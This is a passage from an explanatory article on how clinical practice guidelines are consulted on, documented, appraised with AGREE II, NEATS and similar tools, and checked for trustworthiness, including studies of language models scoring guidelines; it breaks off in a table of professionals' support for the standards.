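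CDC (2022) received about 5,500 public comments on the draft of its guideline on opioids for pain, which replaced one from 2016. A federal advisory committee and peer reviewers also examined the draft. Many members of the public wrote about living with pain, losing someone to an overdose, or being unable to get treatment. They disagreed about how specific the recommendations should be. CDC's account of that dispute is arranged below as a comment log.

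| Comment | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Specific recommendations could turn into rigid policies and laws. | CDC left most doses and durations out of the recommendation statements. | To discourage others from applying them as inflexible rules |
| Recommendations that are too general would give clinicians too little practical advice. | CDC put more detail in the notes and rationale that accompany each recommendation. | To help clinicians weigh benefits and risks for each patient |

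CDC could not have learned from the systematic reviews how legislators and insurers would use a number in a guideline, so this was a good use of consultation. But the change made the recommendations harder to audit. CDC also summarized the comments by theme, without reporting how many people took each side.

The consultation on the draft 2016 guideline had shown how interested parties can use the process. Lin and colleagues studied the organisations that commented and found that about 80% supported the draft, many with suggested changes (Healio, 2017). Pain News Network's *Bias and Conflict of Interest in Opioid Guidelines Study* reports that the study covered 158 organisations, and that 38% of those funded by opioid manufacturers opposed the draft, about twice the overall rate.

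Only 24% of the organisations funded by drug and device companies had disclosed that funding. CDC had not asked them to, and the researchers recommended that it ask in future.

The study doesn't show that the money caused the opposition. Manufacturers may fund groups that already favour opioid treatment, and most of the groups they funded did not oppose the draft. Pacific Standard's *Why Some Doctors’ Groups Blocked Opioid Reform* reports that two of the researchers had written to CDC declaring their "unqualified support" for the guideline, so the researchers were not neutral either. A guideline body should therefore ask all commenters, including supporters, about their funding and earlier positions. It also shouldn't count comments as votes, because an organised campaign can produce thousands of letters that make the same point, and one letter may be enough to identify a trial the draft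 missed.

CDC (2016) also published a summary of comments from an invited stakeholder group and its responses to them. The group included pain societies as well as specialists in geriatrics, obstetrics and paediatrics.

Many public consultations draw few responses. *Geriatric Assessment*, a guideline from the American Society of Clinical Oncology, received two responses, both largely in agreement, during two weeks of open comment in January 2025. *Models of Follow-Up Care and Secondary Prevention Measures for Survivors of Colorectal Cancer* reports 13 responses from a survey of 182 intended users. *Contextualizing guidelines for the health system of Cyprus* reports a participation rate of 20% across three consultations. Such small responses can't show that the profession accepts a guideline, so these bodies depend heavily on the reviewers they invite.

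### Whether review improves recommendations

There is little evidence on this. The most detailed comes from Campbell and colleagues, who examined 183 drafts that NICE's procedures programme put out for a first consultation between December 2009 and December 2014. 853 people and organisations responded, with a median of three per draft, and 24 drafts received no response. The table shows how many drafts NICE changed as a result.

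| What NICE changed | Drafts (of 183) |
|---|---|
| Any part of the guidance | 136 (74.3%) |
| Category of the main recommendation, such as "use only in research" | 5 (2.7%) |
| Wording of the main recommendation | 16 (8.7%) |
| Other recommendations, such as those on consent or training | 57 (31.1%) |
| Other sections, such as descriptions of the procedure and the evidence | 129 (70.5%) |

Consultation often changed the text but rarely changed the decision. In 41 consultations, respondents also supplied studies that NICE added to its evidence summary. Most had appeared after the original search, and NICE's routine repeat search had found them too, though respondents occasionally supplied one that NICE had missed.

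The study counted changes and did not assess whether they were improvements. Its authors include people from NICE and from the committee, and they could not determine the committee's reasons. A low rate of changed verdicts could mean that the drafts were sound or that the committee was reluctant to reconsider. Of the five changes of category, four made a procedure easier to use and one made it harder. Health professionals and their societies sent most of the responses, so the pattern might reflect pressure from people who perform the procedures, but five cases are too few to tell.

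Australia's experience with its alcohol guidelines was similar. *Revision of the Australian guidelines to reduce health risks from drinking alcohol* describes a ten-week consultation that drew 49 submissions. The submissions revealed no factual errors or significant gaps in the evidence, but they led the guideline body to clarify its wording. Four independent experts then reviewed the revised text, and six others reviewed the modelling.

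These results support consultation as a way to find unclear wording and, occasionally, a missing study. They don't show that it leads to better treatment decisions. Researchers could test that by giving independent assessors the draft and final recommendations, unlabelled, and asking which fitted the evidence better.

### Objections after consultation

Influential groups may still oppose a guideline after careful consultation. In 2021 NICE finished a new guideline on ME/CFS, a long-term illness that causes disabling fatigue. According to slides NICE later presented, the committee met 31 times and had agreed its review protocols before it saw the evidence. It found 12 randomized trials of graded exercise therapy, in which patients increase their activity by fixed steps. The evidence was of low or very low quality, the benefits were small and did not last, and some patients reported harm. The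 committee advised against the therapy, reversing NICE's 2007 advice.

NICE then paused publication, saying that the guideline was not "supported by all" and that its recommendations needed the support of those who would carry them out. On 18 October it met 19 outside attendees, including representatives of patient groups and medical royal colleges. The minutes, *Roundtable discussion* (2021), record that some attendees said services did not deliver the therapy as the guideline defined it. Others said they still saw patients harmed by the therapy. NICE published the guideline 11 days later with added explanations, as ME Research UK's *NICE announces publication of updated ME/CFS guideline* (2021) reports. The advice against graded exercise remained, and critics continued to dispute NICE's handling of the evidence, as in *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence*.

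NICE had a practical reason to pause, since doctors who reject a guideline may not follow it. But if a body waits until everyone supports a finished guideline, any group can veto it by holding out. It is better to limit late objections to factual errors and breaches of procedure, as NICE's procedures programme already does in its final check before publication.

The committee had reached its recommendations by consensus, and some members resigned after agreeing to the text. Because the committee had not voted, readers had no vote counts to show how divided it had been.

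### What readers should be able to find

Standard 1 requires the guideline body to make public how it developed and funded the guideline. In practice, a reader needs the following records.

| Record | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Protocol | Whether the panel changed its questions or methods after seeing the evidence |
| Funding | Who paid for the work, and what say they had in it |
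| Members | Which professions and patient groups took part, and which did not |
| Declarations of interest | Which members had conflicts, and how the body handled them |
| Search strategy | Whether another team could repeat the search, and when it ended |
| Evidence tables | Whether the results and certainty ratings support the recommendation |
| Votes | How close each decision was, and who abstained |
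| Dissent | Why some members disagreed |
| Comment log | How the panel answered objections |

The Institute's standards do not fully cover the last three. Panels must explain differences of opinion but need not publish vote counts. They must also keep a written record of their responses to reviewers. The standard does not require them to publish this record, although the Institute's report calls its public availability important to transparency. An unpublished record does little to reassure someone who suspects that the panel ignored criticism.

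The Australasian bronchiolitis guideline has much of this record. Loveys and colleagues registered it in advance with the Guidelines International Network and in PROSPERO, a public register of systematic reviews. They give the date of the last search, 24 January 2024, and report that two members abstained from voting on RSV vaccination. They also report dropping questions about older infants after consulting medical colleges and hospitals on the scope.

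Reporting checklists help guideline bodies avoid omissions. The AGREE Reporting Checklist turns AGREE II's items into a list of what to report. RIGHT's 22 items include the evidence, the recommendations, external review and funding. Loveys and colleagues used the AGREE checklist with CheckUp, a checklist for updated guidelines.

*Methods for the Development of Healthcare Practice Recommendations Using Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses* reproduces the AGREE checklist's five entries on external review, which cover the purpose of the review, its methods, who the reviewers were, what they said, and how the panel used it. The example for the last entry is a statement that the panel considered the results in forming its final recommendations. A panel that rejected every comment could write the same statement, so a completed checklist is no substitute for the log.

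### Reporting the use of AI tools

Guideline bodies can now use AI for tasks such as screening articles, and readers need to know when they do. *Principles for Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Health Guideline Enterprise* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Guidelines International Network's eight principles for this use: transparency, preplanning, additionality (presumably, that the tool should add something of value), credibility, ethics, accountability, compliance and evaluation. A working group developed them through discussion, drawing on a scoping review and practical examples.

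The principles apply from planning a guideline to appraising it, but do not give detailed instructions for particular tools. Sousa-Pinto and colleagues advise panels to report their use of AI in a structured way, involve AI experts and set aside money for the work.

For each task that used AI, a useful report would name the tool and its version, describe what it did and who checked its output, and give its error rate. For the bronchiolitis guideline, for example, two reviewers screened each article independently. If a similar team replaced one reviewer with an AI tool, readers would need to know how many relevant studies the tool missed in a sample that people also screened. A panel that used AI to sort thousands of public comments should report that too, because the panel might never see a comment that the tool misclassified.

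### Review dates and triggers for updating

Standard 8 requires a guideline to state its publication date, the date of its systematic review, and the planned date of the guideline's next review. The first two can be far apart. For example, the bronchiolitis methods paper appeared in July 2025, almost 18 months after the last search.

Shekelle and colleagues, whom the Institute of Medicine cites, listed six changes that may make an update necessary:

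- new evidence on benefits or harms
- new views about which outcomes matter
- new treatments or tests
- evidence that current practice is already optimal
- changes in the value people place on outcomes
- changes in the resources available for care

They applied these criteria to 17 guidelines from a US government agency. Seven needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the status of one was unclear. They advised reassessing every guideline at least every three years.

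A fixed interval does not suit every topic. Johnston and colleagues favoured quarterly literature searches for cancer guidelines. But Eccles updated guidelines on angina and asthma after about three years, and overturned no recommendations and found only one new drug treatment. A body can therefore check on a schedule and rewrite only what has changed. Gartlehner and colleagues compared Shekelle's approach with a full new review on six topics. Shekelle's approach usually left far fewer articles to read, and it missed no study that the assessors considered important.

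Under standard 8.3, a body should update a guideline before the scheduled date if new evidence shows that a recommended treatment causes substantial, previously unknown harm, that another treatment is significantly better, or that the advice applies to new groups of patients. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association assign an analyst and the panel's chair to watch for such evidence. When they revise a whole guideline, they replace half of the panel, so people who did not write the old recommendations help decide whether to keep them.

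## Appraising a guideline with AGREE II

Once a guideline body has published its records, outsiders can judge how well it did its work. Most use AGREE II, which covers much of what the Institute of Medicine's standards cover, in a form that people can score. The manual, the AGREE Next Steps Consortium's *Appraisal of Guidelines for Research & Evaluation II Instrument* (2009), is for policy makers, teachers, clinicians deciding whether to follow a guideline, and guideline bodies checking their own work or adapting someone else's.

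### Preparing and rating

Appraisers start by reading the whole guideline and collecting any other documents on how the panel worked, such as a technical report, a methods manual or the guideline body's conflict-of-interest policy. An appraiser who overlooks the conflict policy will give a low rating for something the body did and reported.

The Consortium recommends at least two appraisers for each guideline and preferably four. The AGREE Research Trust's *AGREE II Instructions* allow appraisers to keep their individual ratings or agree on a joint one. Individual ratings let readers see where the appraisers disagreed, which a joint rating hides. Some teams partly combine these approaches. In *A Systematic Review of Cellulitis Guidelines* (Jacka, Sierla and colleagues, 2025), two appraisers independently rated ten guidelines on a common skin infection. Their ratings differed by four or more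 points on nine items. The appraisers then discussed what the criteria meant, and each reviewed their own scores.

Each item is a statement that appraisers rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A rating of 1 means that the relevant information is missing or very poorly reported. A 7 requires exceptional reporting that meets all the item's criteria. The Consortium did not define each rating in between, so appraisers must judge how much credit a partly documented step deserves.

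| Domain | Items | What appraisers rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope and purpose | 1–3 | The guideline's objectives, its health questions and the people it applies to |
| 2. Stakeholder involvement | 4–6 | The professions on the panel, the views of patients or the public, and the intended users |
| 3. Rigour of development | 7–14 | The search, the selection of studies, the strengths and limits of the evidence, the method for reaching recommendations, benefits and harms, the link from evidence to advice, external review, and updating |
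| 4. Clarity of presentation | 15–17 | Specific wording, the options for care, and how easily readers can find the key recommendations |
| 5. Applicability | 18–21 | Barriers to using the guideline, tools for using it, resource implications, and criteria for auditing it |
| 6. Editorial independence | 22–23 | The funder's influence and the panel members' competing interests |

For each item, the manual lists criteria (specific things the guideline should report) and further considerations about how well the panel did those things. The table below gives three examples, partly quoted from the manual.

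| Item | Criteria | Further considerations |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Panel membership | Each member's name, discipline, institution and location, and "a description of the member's role in the guideline development group" | Whether the members suit the topic, and whether at least one is a methodologist |
| 13. External review | The "purpose and intent of the external review", its methods, who the reviewers were, what they said, and how the panel used it | Whether the reviewers were relevant, and why the guideline body chose them |
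| 23. Competing interests | The "types of competing interests considered", how the guideline body looked for them, what it found, and how they influenced the recommendations | What the guideline body did to limit their influence |

A panel of only surgeons could meet every criterion for item 4 by describing its members fully. It would lose points only if the appraisers took the further considerations seriously. Item 23 is somewhat more demanding than in the 2003 version, which covered only whether the guideline recorded competing interests. In the revision, the Consortium added "and addressed" to that item and created a new item on the strengths and limitations of the evidence.

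Some items won't apply to a given guideline. For example, a guideline on a single drug has little reason to set out every option for care, as item 16 requires. Appraisers can skip the item or rate it 1 and explain why, but the Consortium discourages skipping and wants them to decide in advance. If two appraisers give 6 to both of the other items on clarity, the domain score is 56% if they rate item 16 as 1 and 83% if they skip it.

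### Calculating domain scores

Appraisers add up all their ratings in a domain and rescale the total:

Domain score = (obtained − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) × 100%

In the manual's example, four appraisers give the three items on scope and purpose a total of 53 points. The lowest possible total is 1 × 3 × 4 = 12 and the highest is 7 × 3 × 4 = 84. The domain score is (53 − 12) / (84 − 12) = 41/72, or 57%. The formula subtracts the minimum because the lowest rating for an item is 1, so a guideline that reported nothing would otherwise score 14%.

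The Consortium uses this example only to show the arithmetic, but it also shows how a combined score can hide disagreement. The four appraisers gave 17, 19, 9 and 8 points. The first two alone would have produced a domain score of 83%, and the last two 31%. None of the four gave ratings close to the combined score of 57%, so a published appraisal should report how far its appraisers disagreed.

A single rating also counts for more in a domain with fewer items. The table shows two appraisers' ratings of a guideline in two domains.

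| | Rigour of development | Editorial independence |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 8 | 2 |
| Points obtained | 76 | 12 |
| Minimum | 16 | 4 |
| Maximum | 112 | 28 |
| Calculation | 60/96 | 8/24 |
| Domain score | 62.5% | 33.3% |
| Score if one appraiser adds one point | 63.5% | 37.5% |

One point from one appraiser changes the score for rigour by about 1 percentage point and the score for editorial independence by about 4. A difference of ten percentage points between two guidelines therefore reflects about ten rating points in total on rigour, but only two or three on editorial independence. An appraiser might add that many after finding a conflict-of-interest policy on another web page.

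### Why appraisers should not add the domains together

A guideline can score very well in one domain and badly in another. The table shows six of the ten guidelines that Jacka and colleagues appraised. The last column is a simple average of the domain scores, which the Consortium advises against.

| Guideline | Scope | Stakeholders | Rigour | Clarity | Applicability | Independence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
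| Infectious Diseases Society of America, 2014 | 97% | 58% | 88% | 89% | 71% | 96% | 83% |
| British Lymphology Society, 2022 | 92% | 72% | 81% | 100% | 71% | 33% | 75% |
| Korean Society of Infectious Diseases, 2017 | 92% | 53% | 73% | 83% | 35% | 88% | 71% |
| Australasian Lymphology Association, 2015 | 94% | 47% | 63% | 89% | 48% | 83% | 71% |
| Wounds UK, 2005 | 95% | 36% | 14% | 81% | 63% | 42% | 55% |
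| Italian consensus statement, 2017 | 69% | 25% | 0% | 92% | 25% | 50% | 44% |

The British guideline has a higher average score than the Korean one, even though it scored 33% for editorial independence and the Korean guideline scored 88%. The average hides this difference, which matters to a reader worried about industry influence. The Wounds UK guideline averages 55% despite a rigour score of 14%, because its scope is well described and its writing is clear. Good writing can't make up for a missing evidence search, and if anything, clear advice with no visible basis is more dangerous than vague advice, because clinicians are more likely to follow it.

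### The two overall judgements

After rating the items, each appraiser rates the guideline's overall quality from 1 to 7 and decides whether to recommend it for use, answering "yes", "yes, with modifications" or "no". Appraisers should take the item ratings into account but not calculate the overall rating from them.

Many teams leave out at least one of AGREE II's two overall judgements. *Guideline appraisal with AGREE II* reviewed 118 publications that had appraised 1,453 guidelines, and only 32% of the publications reported both. Of the 70 that rated overall quality, ten had apparently just averaged the domain scores instead of making a separate judgement.

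The same review estimated how much each domain counted when appraisers did use their judgement. Rigour counted most, and a score ten percentage points higher nearly tripled the odds that appraisers would recommend a guideline outright instead of rejecting it. The same increase in editorial independence raised the odds by an estimated 3%, and the interval included no effect. So appraisers were recording poor independence and then largely ignoring it. They may have reasonably doubted that the domain's two items measure a panel's independence well. But a reader who sees only "recommended for use" shouldn't assume that appraisers gave weight to the panel's conflicts of interest.

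### How far appraisers agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between appraisers with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between guidelines rather than between appraisers. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers commonly call values below 0.5 poor and those above 0.75 good.

Four clinicians rated 15 guidelines on underactive thyroid for *Quality-recommendation paradox in adult hypothyroidism guidelines* (Zhi, Yan and colleagues, 2026). The table gives the study's results for one appraiser and for the average of four. The middle column, for the average of two, is calculated from the first with the standard formula, 2r/(1 + r).

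| Domain | One appraiser | Two appraisers (calculated) | Four appraisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and purpose | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stakeholder involvement | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Rigour of development | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Clarity of presentation | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Applicability | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Editorial independence | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

These figures support the Consortium's preference for four appraisers. With two appraisers, only stakeholder involvement would reach the level that researchers call good. The low values for scope and purpose may understate how well the appraisers agreed, because all 15 guidelines scored between 68% and 90% in that domain. When guidelines differ so little, even small disagreements between appraisers make up much of the variation.

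Other teams have had better results with two appraisers. In *A Systematic Critical Appraisal for Non-Pharmacological Management of Osteoarthritis*, pairs who rated 17 guidelines reached ICCs of 0.86 to 0.95. But the sample was small, and the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval was 0.56 or less for four of the six domains. *Reliability and validity of the AGREE instrument used by physical therapists*, which tested the original version of the instrument, reports that reliability improved most between two and three appraisers and that adding more gave inconsistent gains. Three may therefore be a sensible compromise for a team that can't find four.

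More detailed scoring instructions probably help more than extra appraisers. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improvement of Clinical Practice Guideline Appraisal by Human Experts and AI Agents*, appraised 227 guidelines on rehabilitation. Their four appraisers had trained with the manual and done a pilot, yet their ICCs in the first round ranged from −0.09 to 0.66. A negative value means they agreed less than chance would predict. A consensus meeting raised the ICCs to 0.43–0.81. The team then wrote a workbook that divided the seven-point scale into three levels of performance, with examples for each item, and the ICCs rose to 0.84–0.93.

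By then the appraisers had already rated the same guidelines twice and discussed them, so the high agreement can't be attributed to the workbook alone. But agreement stayed high when they later appraised newly published guidelines. High agreement also doesn't show that the ratings are correct, because a mistaken rule in the workbook would lead everyone to make the same mistake.

### Cut-offs that appraisers invent

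AGREE II has no official passing score. The AGREE Research Trust's *AGREE II FAQ* explains that people use the instrument for different purposes, so the importance of each domain will vary. The Trust also sets no minimum level of agreement between appraisers. But people who appraise guidelines usually want to know which ones to use, so they set their own rules.

Jacka and colleagues treated a score above 60% as satisfactory because several earlier reviews had done so. Mao and colleagues required at least 60% in every domain except applicability. In *Are Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Accounting for Adults With Multiple Chronic Diseases?*, the threshold was 50% in every domain. *Guidelines for treating child and adolescent obesity* required 60% for rigour and for at least two other domains. *What are the core recommendations for gout management* required 60% in the three domains its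 reviewers considered most important. Zhi and colleagues averaged all 23 item ratings and recommended guidelines with a mean of at least 5.5. *Methodological quality and clinical applicability of long COVID guidelines and scientific statements* (Montoya Monsalve, Campuzano Cortina and Jiménez Cárdenas, 2026) required 70% for rigour.

The next table applies five of these rules to the four cellulitis guidelines with the highest averages.

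| Rule | American | British | Korean | Australasian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% in every domain except applicability | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 50% in every domain | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Mean item rating of at least 5.5 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 70% for rigour | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 60% for rigour and two other domains | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The number of guidelines that count as good enough ranges from none to all four, depending on the rule. The American guideline fails the strictest rule only because it scored 58% for stakeholder involvement, and one more point from one of the two appraisers would have raised that to 61%. When Mao and colleagues lowered the threshold in their own rule from 60% to 50%, the number of their 227 guidelines that counted as high quality rose from 32 to 68.

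The worst rule in use is probably the one in *Guidelines for the nursing management of gestational diabetes mellitus*, which required 60% of the maximum 161 points. It adds the domains together, so the eight items on rigour carry four times the weight of the two on independence. A guideline with the lowest rating on both independence items and the highest on everything else would score 149 points, or 93%.

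A cut-off can also lead reviewers to odd choices. Montoya Monsalve and colleagues found two versions of a Korean guideline on long COVID. The updated version scored 68.8% for rigour, just under their threshold, and 0% for applicability. The older one scored 95.8% and 75.0%. They prioritised the older version, against their registered protocol, and used the update only as supporting material. They disclosed the decision and their reasons, but a clinician who relied on the older version could miss newer evidence.

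A team that needs a threshold should choose it before seeing any scores and base it on what the guideline is for. For example, a hospital with a limited budget might require a high score for applicability, while a ministry choosing between expensive drugs should require one for editorial independence. The team should publish all six domain scores so that someone with other priorities can apply a different rule.

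### Appraisal by language models

An AGREE II appraisal takes each person about an hour and a half, which makes automation attractive. *Evaluating the Quality of Guidelines Using the AGREE II Tool* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 28 guidelines for measuring drug levels in patients' blood. Human appraisers had already published scores for all 28. The model rated each guideline four times, taking about three minutes per guideline.

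Overall agreement with the human scores was fairly good, with an ICC of 0.753 (95% confidence interval 0.532 to 0.854). The model's scores were 12.5 percentage points higher on average. The average difference was almost zero for clarity of presentation, but the model's scores were 22.3 points higher for stakeholder involvement.

For a single guideline, the average difference between the model's scores and the human scores matters less than the spread. The researchers estimated that about 95% of the model's scores would fall between 30.6 points below the human score and 55.5 points above it. If people scored a domain at 40%, the model's score could plausibly be anything from about 9% to 96%. The study counted any score within 33.3 points of the human one as acceptable, which is generous, and almost a fifth of the domain scores still failed. The human scores had also been public for several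 years, so the model's training data may have included them.

A second comparison found larger errors in the same direction. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* reports that Wan and colleagues had language models appraise 54 documents on day surgery. The models' scores were 22 to 60 points higher than people's, depending on the domain. The models were especially likely to give credit for stakeholder involvement when the document left out the details. This error is especially serious because AGREE II is mainly meant to find such gaps.

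Better instructions helped the models too, though less than they had helped people. Mao and colleagues tested AI agents built on two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, on 221 of their guidelines. With the AGREE II criteria alone, the agents' ICCs with human experts were 0.613 and 0.629. Adding the workbook raised them to 0.709 and 0.687, compared with 0.752 between two people. In a smaller test with six guidelines on knee surgery, DeepSeek-R1 took 5.4 minutes per guideline and the human experts took 11.2, so the time saved may be much less than one would expect from the usual hour and a half.

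All three models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. For now, a model seems most useful for finding the passages relevant to each item. If it has to quote the text behind every rating, a person can quickly check whether the guideline supports that rating.

### Why a high score doesn't make a guideline right

AGREE II does not assess whether a guideline's advice is clinically valid, as the Consortium acknowledged in its 2013 update. For example, the kidney foundation's anaemia guideline would have earned marks for its reviews and disclosure, even though its target turned out to be harmful. The Lyme disease guideline would have lost marks for not describing its methods, but a second panel upheld its advice.

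Appraisers disagree about whether AGREE II measures even the quality of a panel's methods. After dental researchers used it to appraise guidelines on children's dentistry, critics objected that it assesses only reporting. Elagami, Laux and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to: Letter to the Editor*, answered that its rigour domain covers methods such as systematic searches and criteria for selecting evidence. But they agreed that the 25 guidelines that failed their appraisal might still contain sound recommendations.

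The critics are mostly right. To meet the criteria for the item on searching, a guideline must name its databases, dates and search terms and include the full search strategy. A panel could meet all four criteria by carefully describing a search of one unsuitable database. Whether the search suited the question is only one of the further considerations, and appraisers decide how much weight to give those. The instrument therefore measures reporting reliably, but it measures methods only as far as appraisers choose to assess them.

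Good scores also don't settle disagreements between guidelines. Zhi and colleagues recommended both a 2019 guideline from the *BMJ* and a 2013 one from the European Thyroid Association. For patients whose blood tests show a mildly underactive thyroid, the *BMJ* panel advised against routine treatment, while the European panel favoured more active treatment for younger patients and those with certain antibodies. New research in the six years between the guidelines may explain the difference, or the panels may have valued the outcomes differently. A clinician can't tell which explanation is right from the guidelines' rigour scores, which were 91% and 78%.

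An appraiser could also give a guideline full marks for a clear updating procedure when its advice is already out of date. In 2021 the European Society of Cardiology did not recommend SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, for one common type of heart failure. Trials published shortly after the panel's deadline showed with high certainty that the drugs reduce hospital admissions among these patients. Lima and colleagues point out that the society's recommendations were still unchanged in February 2023.

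According to the AGREE Research Trust, appraisers can apply AGREE II to consensus statements and other documents that don't follow standard guideline methods, but these tend to score badly on rigour. The Consortium did not design AGREE II for guidance on running health care organisations. Much of the advice in AI safety best-practice documents is closer to organisational guidance than to advice on choosing a treatment, so anyone who adapts the instrument for them should test its reliability again.

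### Other instruments

AGREE-REX is a companion to AGREE II for appraising the recommendations themselves. Montoya Monsalve and colleagues used both on guidance for long COVID. With AGREE II, they found that applicability was the weakest domain even in the four documents they gave priority, averaging 68%. With AGREE-REX, they also found that the recommendations addressed clinicians much more clearly than patients or the officials who would have to pay for the services. That would help a health ministry deciding whether to adopt a foreign guideline, because it shows what the ministry would have to work out for itself.

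The National Guideline Clearinghouse's instrument, NEATS, turns the Institute of Medicine's eight standards into 15 items. Three of the items concern the systematic review, which AGREE II covers in less detail. Ghadimi, Guyatt and Brignardello‐Petersen (2024), in *Modifications to the NEATS instrument for more appropriate and reproducible assessment*, found two problems when they used NEATS to study how guidelines had changed since 2011. Several items rated only reporting, much as AGREE II does, and appraisers had to choose between ratings such as "good" and "very good" without guidance on how they differed.

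The modified version has ten items. Its authors changed the wording of several so that appraisers would judge the work itself.

| Subject | Original NEATS | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Financial conflicts | The guideline body disclosed and managed them. | It managed them appropriately. |
| Search | The guideline lists databases, search terms and dates. | The search fits the questions, uses adequate databases and is up to date. |
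| Strength of recommendations | The rating takes benefits, harms and evidence into account. | Benefits, harms, patients' values and the certainty of the evidence appropriately informed the rating. |
| Updating | The guideline describes a procedure. | The time frame and the criteria for updating are adequate. |

For each item, appraisers answer yes-or-no questions that lead to a rating. If the first answer is "no" or "unclear", the item gets the lowest rating. This should make ratings more consistent, and it handles undocumented work predictably. Ghadimi and colleagues also named the items they considered critical: conflicts of interest, the selection and synthesis of studies, and the strength of recommendations. This is better than averaging, because high ratings elsewhere can't offset a failure on one of these items. But they built the tool for their own research and have not formally validated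 it, and it covers only financial conflicts.

Clinicians rarely have time for any of these instruments. Lima and colleagues offer them six questions:

1. Are the recommendations clear?
2. Did the panel consider all the alternatives?
3. Did it consider all the outcomes that matter to patients?
4. Does the recommendation rest on an up-to-date systematic review?
5. Does its strength fit the certainty of the evidence?
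6. Could conflicts of interest have influenced it, and if so, did the panel manage them?

Clinicians can apply these questions to a single recommendation, which is usually what they need to judge. One COVID-19 guideline favoured the antiviral drug remdesivir without specifying how ill the patients should be, so that recommendation fails the first question however good the panel's methods were. After the six questions, clinicians still have to ask whether the advice suits their setting, because a strong recommendation for specialist stroke units is little help to a rural clinic with none within reach.

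The questions are harder to answer than they look because a reader has to know the field to notice a missing treatment or harm. The guide also has no scoring rules, so two readers may score the same guideline differently. The table lists suggested users for each instrument.

| Instrument | What it adds | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGREE II | A familiar profile of six scores for comparing many guidelines | It mostly rates reporting. | Researchers, and guideline bodies checking a draft |
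| AGREE-REX | A closer look at the recommendations and whom they serve | It takes extra work on top of AGREE II. | Ministries and others adapting a guideline |
| NEATS | A direct check against the Institute's standards | It has vague rating levels and several items on reporting alone. | People comparing new results with older NEATS studies |
| Modified NEATS | Judgements about methods, with rules for each rating | Nobody has formally validated it. | Journal editors and researchers with some training in methods |
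| Six questions | A quick check of one recommendation | It has no scoring rules and relies on the reader's knowledge. | Clinicians |

A body deciding whether thousands of people should follow a guideline can justify the effort of using two of these tools. It could screen the candidates with AGREE II, then have a specialist and a methodologist together answer the six questions for each important recommendation in the remaining guidelines.

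## Whether the standards have made guidelines more trustworthy

*Trustworthiness of treatment clinical practice guidelines has modestly improved* (Ghadimi, Guyatt and colleagues, 2025) suggests that guidelines have become slightly more trustworthy since 2011. The researchers searched four databases for treatment guidelines in English that drew on a systematic review, and randomly selected 70 from 2010 and 70 from 2022 to compare. Two reviewers independently rated each guideline using the modified version of NEATS, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means acceptable adherence.

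| | 2010 | 2022 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score on the four critical items | 2.28 | 2.74 | 0.46 (0.13 to 0.79) |
| Mean score on all items | 2.20 | 2.52 | 0.32 (0.08 to 0.56) |
| Guidelines averaging 4 or more on the critical items | 2.9% | 18.6% | 15.7 points (5.8 to 25.6) |

The last row corresponds to two guidelines in 2010 and 13 in 2022, so 57 of the 70 newer guidelines still fell short. A minority of guidelines may also account for much of the rise in the mean. If the 11 additional guidelines had otherwise scored the 2010 average, raising their scores to 4 would alone produce more than half of the rise.

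The largest gains were in disclosing funding and in disclosing and managing financial conflicts of interest. Scores for synthesizing evidence, selecting studies and searching for them rose less. The other five items hardly changed: panel composition, rating the strength of recommendations, wording them, external review and updating. Of these, the result for rating strength is the most worrying, because that is the only critical item.

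The survey left out guidelines with no systematic review, so the whole field probably scores lower than these figures suggest. If more guideline bodies began using systematic reviews after 2011, the survey would also have missed that progress, because every guideline in its sample had one.

Older studies also found low compliance, such as the 5% in Grilli and colleagues' study of specialty-society guidelines. In a random sample of 130 guidelines from the National Guideline Clearinghouse, most of which predated the standards, the median guideline met eight of the 18 requirements that reviewers checked. These results can't be combined to show a trend because each team measured compliance differently. Even studies that use NEATS may not be comparable, since *Adherence of Clinical Practice Guidelines for Pharmacologic Treatments of Hospitalized Patients*, on COVID-19 guidelines, used the original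 version instead of the modified one.

### Why the standards may not be the cause

Guidelines were already improving before 2011. The Institute of Medicine acknowledged this in its report, though it thought progress had been too slow. With data from only two years, Ghadimi and colleagues can't show whether the improvement sped up after the standards appeared or continued at the same pace.

Guideline bodies had other influences during those 12 years, including AGREE II, GRADE, the Network's standards and conflict-of-interest principles, and the Open Payments database. Several of these could have raised the scores for conflicts of interest even without the Institute's standards.

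Some of the rise may reflect better reporting. The modified NEATS gives undocumented work the lowest rating, so a body that had always managed conflicts of interest well but began describing its procedure only after 2010 would score higher for the same work. The survey also used its authors' own unvalidated instrument.

A stronger study would sample guidelines from every year and compare those from American bodies, the Institute's main audience, with those from bodies elsewhere. If the American guidelines improved faster after 2011, the standards would be a more likely cause. The comparison would still be imperfect, because guideline bodies in other countries also read the Institute's report.

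### What guideline professionals think of the standards

In their needs survey, Wolfkiel and colleagues asked people who write guidelines for a living what they thought of the standards. They sent a questionnaire on the 20 sub-standards to about 50 professionals in June 2021 and later advertised it more widely. When responses levelled off at 25, they sent a shorter questionnaire to people who had not replied and received 22 responses. The table lists support for each standard next to the change that Ghadimi and colleagues found. Support is the share of the 25 respondents who thought a standard "holds now and in the future", averaged over its sub-standards.

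| Standard | Support | Change in guidelines, 2010 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency | 96% | Among the largest gains (funding only) |
| 2. Conflict of interest | 69% | Among the largest gains (financial conflicts only) |
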